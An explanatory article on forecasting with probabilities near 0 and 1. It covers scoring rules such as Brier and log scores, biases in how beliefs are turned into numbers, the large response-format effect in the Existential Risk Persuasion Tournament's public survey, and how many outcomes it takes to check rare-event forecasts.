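# Extreme Probabilities in Forecasting: Accuracy, Rounding and Aggregation Near 0 and 1

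## What extreme probabilities are and how forecasts are scored

An extreme probability is one close to 0 or 1 (5% or less, or 95% or more), though some studies use different cutoffs. People who plan for floods, wars and industrial accidents depend on extreme probabilities because the worst events are mostly unlikely in any given year.

Extreme probabilities are hard to check. Suppose two engineers forecast whether a dam will fail within a year. One says 1%, the other says 0.1%, and the dam holds. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It ranges from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible. The first engineer scores 0.0001 and the second 0.000001, a difference of less than 0.0001. Yet the first engineer thinks the danger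 is ten times as great, and a town that would pay for repairs at 1% might reasonably leave the dam alone at 0.1%.

### Probability, odds and log odds

A probability p is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely an event is. The odds of the event are p/(1−p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. They are also symmetric around 50%, so 1% has log odds of −4.60 and 99% has log odds of +4.60.

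| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −9.21 |

Each row is between 2.2 and 2.4 lower in log odds than the one above it, although the steps in percentage points are 40, 9, 0.9 and 0.09. Equal steps in percentage points can be very unequal steps in odds. Going from 50% to 51% raises the odds by 4%, while going from 1% to 2% doubles them. Going from 1% to 0 is also a change of one percentage point, but it is an infinite distance in log odds.

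The log-odds scale is useful because it measures evidence. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new information, multiplies the old odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the new information is if the event will happen than if it won't. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Bayes' rule*, takes logarithms of both sides, which turns the multiplication into addition. Suppose an inspector finds a kind of crack that is ten times as common in dams about to fail as in sound ones. This adds 2.3 to anyone's log odds. The engineer at 0.1% moves to about 1%, the engineer at 1% moves to about 9%, and someone at 50% moves to 91%. On this scale, the two engineers' original forecasts therefore differ by roughly the amount that one such crack would move either of them.

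Log odds measure the strength of the evidence behind a forecast, but the change in expected loss depends on the change in percentage points. If the dam's failure would cost $100 million, lowering its probability from 1% to 0.1% reduces the expected loss by $0.9 million, and so does lowering it from 50% to 49.1%.

### Calibration and discrimination

No single outcome can prove that 1% was the wrong number. Friedman, Baker and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, give the example of an analyst who puts a candidate's chances at 70% and sees the candidate lose. It is hard to tell how much of the error was poor judgment and how much was bad luck. Accuracy is easier to judge over many forecasts, where researchers look at two separate qualities described by Mandel and Barnes (2014) in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. Calibration is agreement between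 the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 1% chance, about one in a hundred of them will happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

A forecaster can have calibration without discrimination, or discrimination without calibration. If 10 events happen across 1,000 questions, a forecaster who says 1% every time has perfect calibration and no discrimination. A second forecaster says 45% on 20 of the questions, where nine of the events happen, and 0.1% on the other 980, where one happens. Her calibration is almost as good, and her forecasts also show which questions are more likely to have an event.

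The average Brier score combines the two qualities. Mandel and Barnes split it into three parts:

average Brier score = base-rate variance − discrimination + miscalibration

The base rate is how often this kind of event happens, here 1%, and its variance is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.0099. The forecaster who always says 1% scores exactly 0.0099. Discrimination lowers her colleague's score by 0.0040, to 0.0059.

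Forecasters cannot control the base-rate variance, which shrinks as events get rarer. Somebody who answered 0 to all 1,000 questions would score 0.0100, which looks very good next to the 0.25 that anybody can get by always saying 50%. As Tetlock and Mellers (2014) note in *Judging political judgment*, a good Brier score for weather forecasts is much easier to get in Phoenix, where the weather hardly varies, than in St. Louis. A low score on rare events is therefore weak evidence of skill unless it can be compared with somebody else's score on the same questions.

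Calibration is also slow to check when events are rare. If the true rate is 1%, a run of 100 independent questions has a 37% chance of containing no events, and that chance drops below 5% only after about 300 questions. If the true rate is 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 questions. Few forecasters answer that many questions, and even fewer answer that many independent ones.

### What makes a scoring rule proper

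Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau was concerned that forecasters who knew how they would be scored could tailor their forecasts to the scoring scheme instead of the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that would give them no reason to do so. It adds up the squared errors over every possible outcome, so on a yes/no question it runs from 0 to 2. Some later work keeps that scale. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), a 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Friedman and colleagues halve the total, as in the dam example, so a 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Anyone comparing published Brier scores therefore has to check which scale each one uses.

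The property that Brier was after now has a name. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster can expect no better score than the one she gets by stating what she really believes, and strictly proper if every other answer does worse. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Let q be the forecaster's belief and p the number she states. Her expected score is

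q(1−p)² + (1−q)p² = q(1−q) + (p−q)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term. The second is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so she gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. The second term also gives how much rounding a forecast worsens its expected score.

A rule that penalizes the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, fails this test. For a belief q and a forecast p, the expected penalty is q + p(1−2q), which is smallest at p = 0 whenever q is below 50%. An engineer would therefore do best to forecast 0 whether she believed the probability was 1% or 40%, and the record would contain many extreme forecasts that did not match anyone's beliefs.

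The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. In its penalty form, it is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected penalty is −q ln p − (1−q) ln(1−p), and setting its slope to zero gives p = q. The two scores penalize errors by different amounts, and the difference is enormous near 0 and 1.

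| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event fails to happen | Log, event happens | Log, event fails to happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.810 | 0.105 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gives 99% to an event that doesn't happen receives almost the maximum penalty, and a forecast of 99.9% would have added only 0.018. Under the log score, moving from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the penalty, and each further nine adds another 2.3.

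The same pattern appears in long-run averages. For the events that happen 1% of the time, a forecaster who always says 0.1% understates the risk tenfold. Compared with a forecaster who always says 1%, their average Brier score is 0.8% worse (0.00998 against 0.00990), but their average log score is 25% worse (0.070 against 0.056).

### Which score suits rare events

Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, thinks this insensitivity disqualifies the Brier score altogether. In his example, an event has a true probability of 10%, one forecaster always says 0%, and another always says 25%. The Brier score favors the first forecaster by 1/80. The ranking is the same when the true probability is 0.1% and the forecasts are 0% and 0.25%. Jewson considers the forecast of 0% a disaster in both cases because it rules out something that sometimes happens, whereas the other forecast is only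 a bit high.

The example shows that the Brier score measures error in percentage points, so 0 counts as closer to 10% than 25% does, even though 0 is infinitely far from 10% in log odds. It doesn't show that the score rewards lying, since an honest forecast of 10% would beat both forecasters.

Whether that matters depends on what people will do with the forecast. Suppose repairing a dam costs $1 million and would certainly prevent a failure that costs $200 million. Repair saves money on average whenever the probability of failure is above 0.5%. Owners with different costs will have different thresholds. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result that a proper score for yes/no events amounts to a weighted total over all such thresholds. The Brier score weights them equally, so the range from 0.1% to 1% gets 0.9% of the weight. The log score weights each threshold q by 1/(q(1−q)), so the weight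 between any two thresholds equals their distance in log odds. The range from 0.1% to 1% then gets a weight of 2.31, slightly more than the 2.20 for the range from 10% to 50%.

So if real decisions depend on whether a risk is 1% or 0.1%, the log score is better. Most work on scoring reaches the same conclusion. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters, and *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) prefers it for seasonal forecasts of drought in the UK. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) accepts the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous. The log score's drawback is that a single surprise can outweigh a long record, which makes averages over a few hundred questions unstable.

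Neither the Brier score nor the log score accounts for how much an event matters. Tetlock and Mellers point out that the Brier score treats underprediction and overprediction as equally bad, and that an analyst whose only error was missing World War III should not expect public acclaim. The log score has the same symmetry. If an event forecast at 0.1% happens, the penalty is 6.9 whether the event was a nuclear war or a cabinet reshuffle.

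### Why forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 are a mistake

Under the log score, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0 takes an infinite penalty if it happens, and their average score stays infinite however well they do on other forecasts. In the tournament data that Friedman and colleagues analyzed, 19% of the forecasts were exactly 0 or 1, so anyone using the log score would have to change those forecasts first. Friedman and colleagues preferred the Brier score partly for this reason.

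*AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast, proves that the log score is no longer proper if its penalty is capped to handle forecasts of exactly 0 and 1, for instance by treating any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. With that floor, a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.05% chance gets the same score for saying 0 as for saying 0.05% if the event happens, and a slightly better one if it doesn't. The incentive to say 0 extends above the floor, because it gives the best expected score to anyone whose belief is under about 0.27%. A tournament could instead refuse forecasts of exactly 0 and 1.

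Bayes' rule gives another reason to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1, independent of scoring. A probability of 0 means odds of 0, which remain 0 when multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio. A forecaster who assigned the dam a zero probability of failure and followed the rule would still assign it zero while water poured through the wall. A probability of 1 can't be revised either.

The statistician Dennis Lindley called the remedy Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The rule reserves probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are logically false or true. Lindley would leave a small probability, perhaps one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten million would raise that probability to 91%, but it would not change a probability of 0.

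Many people who type 0% mean "well under half a percent" and would soon change their minds given contrary evidence. The Brier score gives them little reason to be more careful, because writing 0 when they believe 0.4% worsens their score by only 0.000016 on average. But readers can't tell whether the 0 meant one in 300 or one in a million.

### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what researchers know about the accuracy of such numbers comes from forecasting tournaments and studies of intelligence work. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, sponsored the biggest tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015. It funded five university groups to forecast world events and ranked them by Brier score (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*). The Good Judgment Project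 (GJP), which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led at the University of Pennsylvania, won in each of the four years. IARPA stopped funding the other four groups after the second year (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017, *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*).

GJP's volunteer forecasters gave probabilities from 0% to 100% on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and could revise them as often as they liked until the question closed. GJP combined their answers by several methods, including extremizing, which moves an average closer to 0 or 1. At the end of each year it gave the most accurate 2% the title of superforecaster and grouped them into teams; others have since earned the title on similar records. The data set of Friedman and colleagues contains 888,328 of the project's forecasts, made on average 76 days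 before the question closed. Evidence of this kind covers events a few months away, mostly with probabilities between 1% and 99%. The arithmetic of odds and scores also works at 0.01%, but that doesn't show whether people can tell 0.01% from 0.1%.

Studies of intelligence work examine the judgments of professionals. Mandel and Barnes collected 1,514 forecasts from reports that a Canadian strategic intelligence unit wrote between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had assigned numbers to phrases in their forecasts, such as 1 in 10 for "very unlikely". Nearly all the forecasts covered periods of less than a year. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyzes more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners.

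## How beliefs about very likely and very unlikely events become numbers

Forecasters have to turn memories, arguments and hunches into a number, usually on a scale that somebody else designed. Small errors in this process matter most near 0 and 1. If a forecaster's belief is 1%, an error of two percentage points can only raise the answer, because the scale stops at 0.

### Random error on a bounded scale

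Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, built a simple model of the effects of such errors. In their model, a person judges how likely an event is by counting the remembered cases that include it, and misreads each memory with a small probability d, which is the same whether or not the memory includes the event.

Suppose an engineer remembers 1,000 dams, ten of which failed, and misreads 5% of her memories. On average she counts 9.5 of the ten failures. She also counts 49.5 of the 990 sound dams as failures, so her total is 59 and her answer is 5.9%, although the true rate is 1%. In general,

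average answer = (1−d)p + d(1−p) = (1−2d)p + d

| True probability | Average answer, d = 1% | Average answer, d = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 14% |
| 1% | 1.98% | 5.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.10% | 5.09% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 5.01% |

The same thing happens at the top of the scale, where a true 99% becomes 94.1%. Answers in the middle barely change. Near the bottom, 1% becomes 5.9% and 0.01% becomes 5.0%, so a hundredfold difference shrinks to a ratio of about 1.2.

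Single answers also vary around these averages, with a variance of d(1−d)/m for a person with m memories. For the engineer, the standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points. If she judged two kinds of dam with true rates of 1% and 0.1%, she would rate the safer kind as more dangerous about one time in five.

A reader can't reliably recover the 1% by reversing the formula, because nobody knows a forecaster's error rate, d, precisely enough. An answer of 5.9% corresponds to a true probability of 1% if d is 5%, but to 2.1% if d is 4%, 0.4% if d is 5.5%, and a negative number if d is 6%.

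Costello and Watts tested the model with sums in which the errors should cancel. Probability theory requires that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) equal zero. Since the two additions add as much error as the two subtractions remove, people's average answers should also sum to zero, even when each answer is biased. In two experiments, the sums came very close to zero. This is good evidence that random error causes much of the bias, but the model can't fully explain estimates for very rare events. Taken literally, it implies that average answers never fall below d, yet people who know the statistics on lightning deaths can give an answer far below 1%.

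The distortion also depends on the scale on which the errors occur. If three forecasters should all say 1%, but one's log odds are 2.3 too low and another's are 2.3 too high, they will say 0.1%, 9.2% and 1%. The average is 3.4%, but the median is 1%. Some methods of combining forecasts extremize, or move the combined forecast closer to 0 or 1, partly because errors like these pull the average toward 50%.

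Random error can also make the same forecaster look underconfident and overconfident at once. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalyzed three studies and obtained both results from the same data, depending on the method of analysis. In a made-up example, half of 2,000 questions have a true probability of 1% and half have 10%, and a forecaster mixes up the two kinds a fifth of the time. On the 1,000 questions where the true probability is 1%, she says 1% 800 times and 10% 200 times, so her average forecast is 2.8% and she looks underconfident. But of the 1,000 questions where she says 1%, 200 have a true probability of 10%, so on average 2.8% of the events happen and she looks overconfident.

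Nobody knows the true probability of a coup, so studies of real forecasts have to group questions by the probability the forecaster gave. Random error therefore tends to make extreme forecasts look overconfident in these studies, even when the forecaster has no preference for certainty. Researchers dispute how much of the overconfidence that psychologists observe comes from this effect. *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000) is a critique of Erev and colleagues, published in the same journal as their paper.

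### Before and after somebody asks

All of this concerns events that a person has stopped to think about, but most rare events get no thought at all. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes how people underweight or ignore tiny probabilities until a question draws attention to them, and then overweight them. The paper compares this to the Heisenberg effect in physics, in which measuring something disturbs it.

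Someone who relies on 50 years of experience may neglect a disaster with a 1% chance each year, because there is a 61% chance that it didn't happen in that time.

For the overweighting, Karger and colleagues point to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. In the version from 1992, a person treats a probability p of winning as if it had the weight

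w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ at about 0.61 for a typical participant. A 1% chance then counts as 5.5%, a 0.1% chance as 1.4%, and a 99% chance as 91%.

This is weaker evidence about forecasting than it looks, because the experimenters told participants that the probability was 1%, and the weights describe how they then chose. A forecaster has to estimate the probability herself. She may overestimate how likely a rare event is, and whoever reads her forecast may then give that probability too much weight when acting on it. The experiments with gambles measured only this overweighting.

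If Karger and colleagues are right, though, there is no neutral way to find out what people believe about a risk they have never considered, because asking about it in a survey can produce an exaggerated number and leaving it out produces no number.

### Lists of outcomes and round numbers

The other outcomes listed on a form also affect the answer. In 2005, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argued that people start by dividing the probability equally among the listed outcomes, then adjust too little for what they know. If a forecaster gives weight w to the equal split and 1−w to her real belief p, her answer for one of n listed outcomes is (1−w)p + w/n.

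If w is 10% and a dam has a 1% chance of failing, a forecaster whose form lists "fails" and "holds" gives "fails" 5.9%. If the form instead lists five kinds of failure and "holds", her answers for the five failures add up to 9.2%. With two outcomes, the formula is the same as Costello and Watts's, with w equal to 2d, so we can't tell from an average answer of 5.9% whether random error or the list produced it.

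In experiments, the economist Daniel Benjamin and his coauthors asked people many different questions about the same random samples and found that the probability people gave an outcome depended systematically on the list of categories they were offered. The researchers describe these "bin effects" as large.

The inflation gets worse when people judge each cause in a separate question, because then nothing makes the answers add up to 100%. In the model of Costello and Watts, splitting an event into n parts raises the total by (n−1)d. With d at 5%, somebody asked about five separate causes of a 1% event would give answers adding up to 25.9% on average, against 5.9% for the event as a whole. Psychologists call this subadditivity. Tversky and Derek Koehler had explained it by attention, arguing that naming the components of an event makes it seem more likely. Costello and Watts object that people's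 answers for an event and its opposite add up to about 100% on average, which follows from the formula in their error model but which Tversky and Koehler had to add as a separate rule. Under either explanation, asking people in a survey about nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids one by one will probably produce a higher total probability than asking about all disasters together.

People also prefer round numbers. Pamela Giustinelli, Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari studied this in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, using the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans that asks for the percent chance of future events. Answers cluster at multiples of 5 and 10. But about half of respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the center, while only about 5% did the reverse. Someone who rounds 27% or 34% to 30% may still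 distinguish 2% from 3%.

Encouragingly, this means that many people notice that a percentage point matters more near 0% and 100%. Noticing this doesn't help much below 1%, though. If a form accepts only whole percents, a person who believes 0.4% must choose between 0, which is infinitely far away in log odds, and 1%, which is two and a half times too high. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project (GJP) had the same habit of rounding.

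Round answers can also make a group look more certain than it is. If a third of the people in a survey say exactly 1%, the median may be 1% in almost any random subset of respondents, and the confidence interval around it will be narrow. Readers can learn little from that interval about how far apart the respondents are, or whether those who said 1% meant 0.6% or 1.4%.

### The public survey that accompanied the XPT

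The most striking evidence on response formats comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), organized by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Between June and October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about global catastrophes. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) introduced the full report on the tournament, which also describes a survey of the public. Its 912 respondents were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with FRI.

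FRI first asked the public for percentages. The median answers were a 5% chance that humanity will be extinct by 2100 and a 2% chance that AI will have caused its extinction. These were close to the experts' medians of 6% and 3%, and above the superforecasters' 1% and 0.38%.

In a follow-up survey, FRI asked people from the same sample about extinction in a different format. It showed them ten example probabilities, including a 1-in-2 chance that a fair coin lands tails, a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a 1-in-10,000,000 chance that a random newborn becomes a US president. Respondents then filled in X in "1-in-X chance". This time the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

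When respondents saw a different form, the first estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000, almost six orders of magnitude each. The drop for extinction is about 13.6 in log odds. An engineer would need six separate pieces of evidence, each ten times as common in sound dams as in failing ones, to lower her estimate that a dam will fail by that much.

The median respondent is unlikely to have held either view firmly. A 5% chance of extinction by 2100 is about the chance of getting four or five heads in a row with a fair coin, while 1 in 15 million is a fiftieth of a given person's chance of dying from lightning. Many people probably had no number in mind until FRI asked for one, and took their idea of what counts as "very unlikely" from the form.

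The survey can't show which part of the form did it, because FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time.

| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 5% | not tested |
| 1-in-X chance | not tested | 1 in 15 million |

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about the cause in the comments. One thought the format was mainly responsible, because people see percentages in elections and weather forecasts, where most numbers lie between 5% and 95%, and see odds of one in a million in lotteries. On this view, a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low and a 1-in-1,000 chance sounds high, though they are the same. Another expected the examples to matter more, because a list of very rare events encourages people to give similarly small probabilities. The medians are consistent with this second explanation, since 1 in 15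 million and 1 in 30 million are both not far below the 1 in 10 million given for the future president.

The commenter who suspected that the examples lowered the estimates proposed a test that would largely show whether the examples or the answer format was responsible. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. Another would answer in the 1-in-X format after seeing common events, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five and a 1-in-100 lifetime chance of dying in a car accident. If the examples are responsible, the first group's estimates should fall sharply and the second group's should stay high. If the format is responsible, the reverse should happen.

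The 1-in-X format also leaves no way to answer zero, so a person who considers extinction impossible has to pick some enormous X instead. This can't explain the whole gap, because the median on the percentage form was 5%, so fewer than half of the respondents can have answered 0%.

Older surveys compared in *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* suggest that a median can be tiny without 1-in-X answers or a list of rare events. Greenberg used the same wording for the extinction question in two surveys, each with more than 200 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The median was 1% in one and 0.00001% in the other, a hundred thousand times lower. Greenberg had offered eighteen possible answers, six of them below 1%. In a 2015 survey by Randle and Eckersley, the lowest possible answer was 1 in 100, labeled "No chance, almost no chance".

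Greenberg's result also shows how medians can mislead. If about half of a group puts the chance of extinction at a few percent and the other half considers it practically impossible, the median falls in the gap between them, and a handful of people can move it by several orders of magnitude. FRI asked the same sample twice, so chance differences between samples probably don't explain its result. But the median can fall by six orders of magnitude without each respondent's answer falling by that much.

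### Whether experts would have changed their answers

The XPT's superforecasters and experts gave their forecasts as percentages, so it matters a great deal whether the 1-in-X format would have changed their answers too. An FRI employee, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, thought it would have affected them less, because most of the experts already had considered views on these risks and superforecasters are more fluent in probability than the average graduate.

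The commenter who had raised the problem agreed that superforecasters and experts would move less than the public, but pointed out that the public had moved by six orders of magnitude, so a smaller shift could still be very large. Suppose the superforecasters' estimates fell by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four. The superforecasters' 1% for extinction would become 1 in 100,000, and the experts' 3% for extinction caused by AI would become 3 in a million. The median expert's estimate, which people cite as a reason to worry about AI, would then be a much weaker reason.

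Superforecasters do not seem to have felt confined to whole percents. Their medians included 0.074% for extinction through nuclear war and 0.01% for extinction through engineered pathogens, and their highest estimate for AI was about 100 billion times their lowest. Because they were clearly willing to use values below 1%, a different response format is unlikely to make their estimates collapse as the public's did. It could still shift them by a factor of ten or a hundred, which would be enough to change many decisions. Measuring any such shift would require asking some experts in each format, which FRI didn't do in the tournament.

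Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events, and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

### Better ways to ask

Early forecasting tournaments had little reason to work on the problem of forecasting rarer events. The superforecasting program was meant to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgments, which required questions that resolved quickly (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022). Researchers have since proposed remedies for rarer events but have tested very few of them.

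One remedy is to magnify the bottom of the scale. Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Jürgen Maurer tried this in *Assessing small non-zero perceptions of chance* (2011), a study of how people judged their risk of catching and dying from swine flu. Participants first answered on a scale from 0% to 100%, and anyone who chose a point between 0 and 1% got a follow-up question with more options in that range. Fewer people then answered 0%, and the revised answers better predicted their attitudes and what they said they did about the flu. The extra digits therefore carried information about what people thought, though the study didn't address whether the answers were accurate.

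Using a smaller unit has a similar effect. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, used micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death, to estimate the risk of dying within a month from a nuclear explosion in London. Eight forecasters' combined answer was 24 micromorts, with a range from 7 to 61 after excluding the highest and lowest answers. On a form that only allowed whole percents, all of those answers would have been 0.

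Commenting on FRI's post about its plans, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), a reader named Stan Pinsent suggested asking for 1-in-X answers. He also suggested that forecasters first choose an order of magnitude, deciding whether a risk is between 1% and 10%, between 0.1% and 1%, or lower, and only then narrow it down. This forces them to think about the part of the answer that matters most. But if Fox and Clemen are right, a list of magnitudes that runs down to 1 in a billion will draw lower answers than one that stops at 1 in 10,000.

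FRI was considering asking forecasters to compare catastrophes with known risks, such as whether a catastrophe is more or less likely than being struck by lightning. Researchers who study perception often use such comparisons, because people tend to be better at saying which of two weights is heavier than at estimating a weight in grams. But the public survey, whose examples were also known risks, shows the danger that the comparisons may influence the answers. A researcher could test for this by giving different people different comparisons and checking whether their answers agree.

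Karger and colleagues would ask forecasters how many people a cause would have to kill before they considered the outcome less than 1% likely, or less than 0.1%, instead of asking how likely it is to kill a million people. Forecasters choose the death counts themselves, so no list of categories suggests an answer, but they still have to know what 0.1% means.

They also recommend breaking a rare event into a chain of conditional steps, none of which is very unlikely. For example, a disaster might require three things in a row, each with a 10% chance given the one before, so that its probability is 0.1%. In the error model with d at 5%, a person who judged the disaster directly would say 5.09% on average. If the same error affected each step, the person would say 14% for each, and the product would be 0.27%. (This is only an illustration, because the 2012 version of the model doesn't cover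 conditional probabilities.) The improvement is large, but it depends on the disaster having no other route, because the chain leaves out any that the forecaster forgot. Dividing an event into separate causes, rather than steps, inflates the total.

Consistency checks can be done without knowing outcomes, so they are attractive for events that may never happen. Karger and colleagues would check whether a forecaster thinks war is less likely over the next three years than in one of those years, or less likely anywhere than in a single region. Pinsent would use a form that shows people what their answers imply. If someone puts the risk of extinction at 1% from all biological causes and 0.8% from natural pandemics, the form would show that natural pandemics account for 80% of the biological risk and let them revise their answers.

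Such checks would not have caught the problem in the public survey. In each format, the median for AI was lower than the median for all causes by a believable amount (2% and 5% in one, 1 in 30 million and 1 in 15 million in the other), so the medians were consistent within each format. The contradiction appears only when the same people answer in both formats, so a form would have to ask for both and show people the discrepancy.

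Some of the trouble may come from forecasters picturing a different event from the one in the question. In a comment on Morris's post, Vasco Grilo noted that the XPT had questions about catastrophes that kill 10% of humanity and about extinction, defined as a population of no more than about 5,000, but nothing in between. Grilo suspects that many forecasters who answered the extinction question were imagining the loss of 99% or 99.99% of humanity. A fall to 5,000 people is a loss of 99.99994%, which could be far less likely. Asking about intermediate losses would reveal the difference.

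Feedback is the hardest thing to provide. Karger and colleagues propose practice in simulated worlds, where the researchers set the true probabilities and can tell a forecaster whether her 0.1% should have been 0.01%. They admit that, in a century of research, skills have proved hard to transfer from one subject to another, so a person who learns to recognize one-in-a-thousand events in a simulated climate may be no better at recognizing them when forecasting nuclear war.

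Morris describes why it matters whether forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%. Some advocates of precaution argue that if they can't, society should treat every catastrophe forecast at 0.000001% as if it were a thousand times more likely. Pinsent answered that the errors are mostly overestimates, because people say 0.001% for anything very rare and seldom go lower by mistake. The public survey suggests that this depends on the answer format, since the median respondent went below 0.00001% without apparent difficulty when giving 1-in-X answers.

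The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) planned to study the question by checking whether well-paid top forecasters contradict themselves about very small probabilities, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds. In 2023 it was already testing new ways of asking forecasters for these probabilities. In September 2025 its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as "coming soon", and FRI does not appear to have published results since.

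## How accurate near-certain forecasts are in tournaments and prediction markets

Even with a better form, small probabilities can only be checked against a large number of outcomes. If none of n dams fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At that rate, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Showing that a risk is below 1% therefore takes about 300 dams without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one dam fails, the number required rises by more than half.

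| Events seen | Cases for "below 1%" | Cases for "below 0.1%" | Cases for "below 0.02%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 24,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 31,000 |

Forecasters can also fail this test when they are right. If the true rate is 0.5%, then "below 1%" is correct, but in only 22% of runs of 300 forecasts will none of the events happen. The same numbers apply at the top of the scale, where the rare event is that something forecast at 99% doesn't happen.

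### Related questions and wrong resolutions

The rule of three assumes that cases are independent, but forecasting questions often aren't. If 3,000 questions form 300 groups of ten, and the ten questions in each group always have the same answer, they provide only as much evidence as 300 independent questions. More generally, n questions in groups of m provide about as much evidence as n/(1+(m−1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between two answers in the same group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 3,000 questions are equivalent to about 545 independent ones.

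Forecasts on related questions also tend to be wrong at the same time. Someone who puts each of 50 banks' annual chance of failing at 1% may see none fail for a decade and then twenty fail in one week. Until that week, the forecasts look more accurate than they are.

Someone also has to judge what happened, and that judgment can be wrong. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) gives the example of a tournament question that asked whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The answer depends on what counts as a violent incident and on whether anyone reported the death. If the true rate of events is p and a fraction e of questions get the wrong answer, the recorded rate is (1−e)p + e(1−p), the same formula as for the engineer who misreads her memories.

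If the true rate is 0.1% and the outcome is recorded wrongly on 0.5% of questions, the recorded rate is about 0.6%. In 3,000 questions there would be about three real events and fifteen false ones, and a perfect forecaster would appear to have understated the risk sixfold. Adding more questions doesn't help, because the errors grow in proportion. Rechecking every reported event can remove the false ones, and takes little work when there are only eighteen to check. Finding real events that were recorded as "no" takes much more work, because it means rechecking the other 2,982 questions.

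### Confident forecasts in the Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project (GJP) has one of the largest records of this kind. Moore and colleagues analyzed 494,552 of its forecasts, from 2,860 people over three years. But these forecasts covered only 344 questions, so there are only 344 outcomes to check them against. If all 344 had been independent events forecast at 0.1%, and none had happened, the 95% upper bound on their true rate would still have been about 0.9%.

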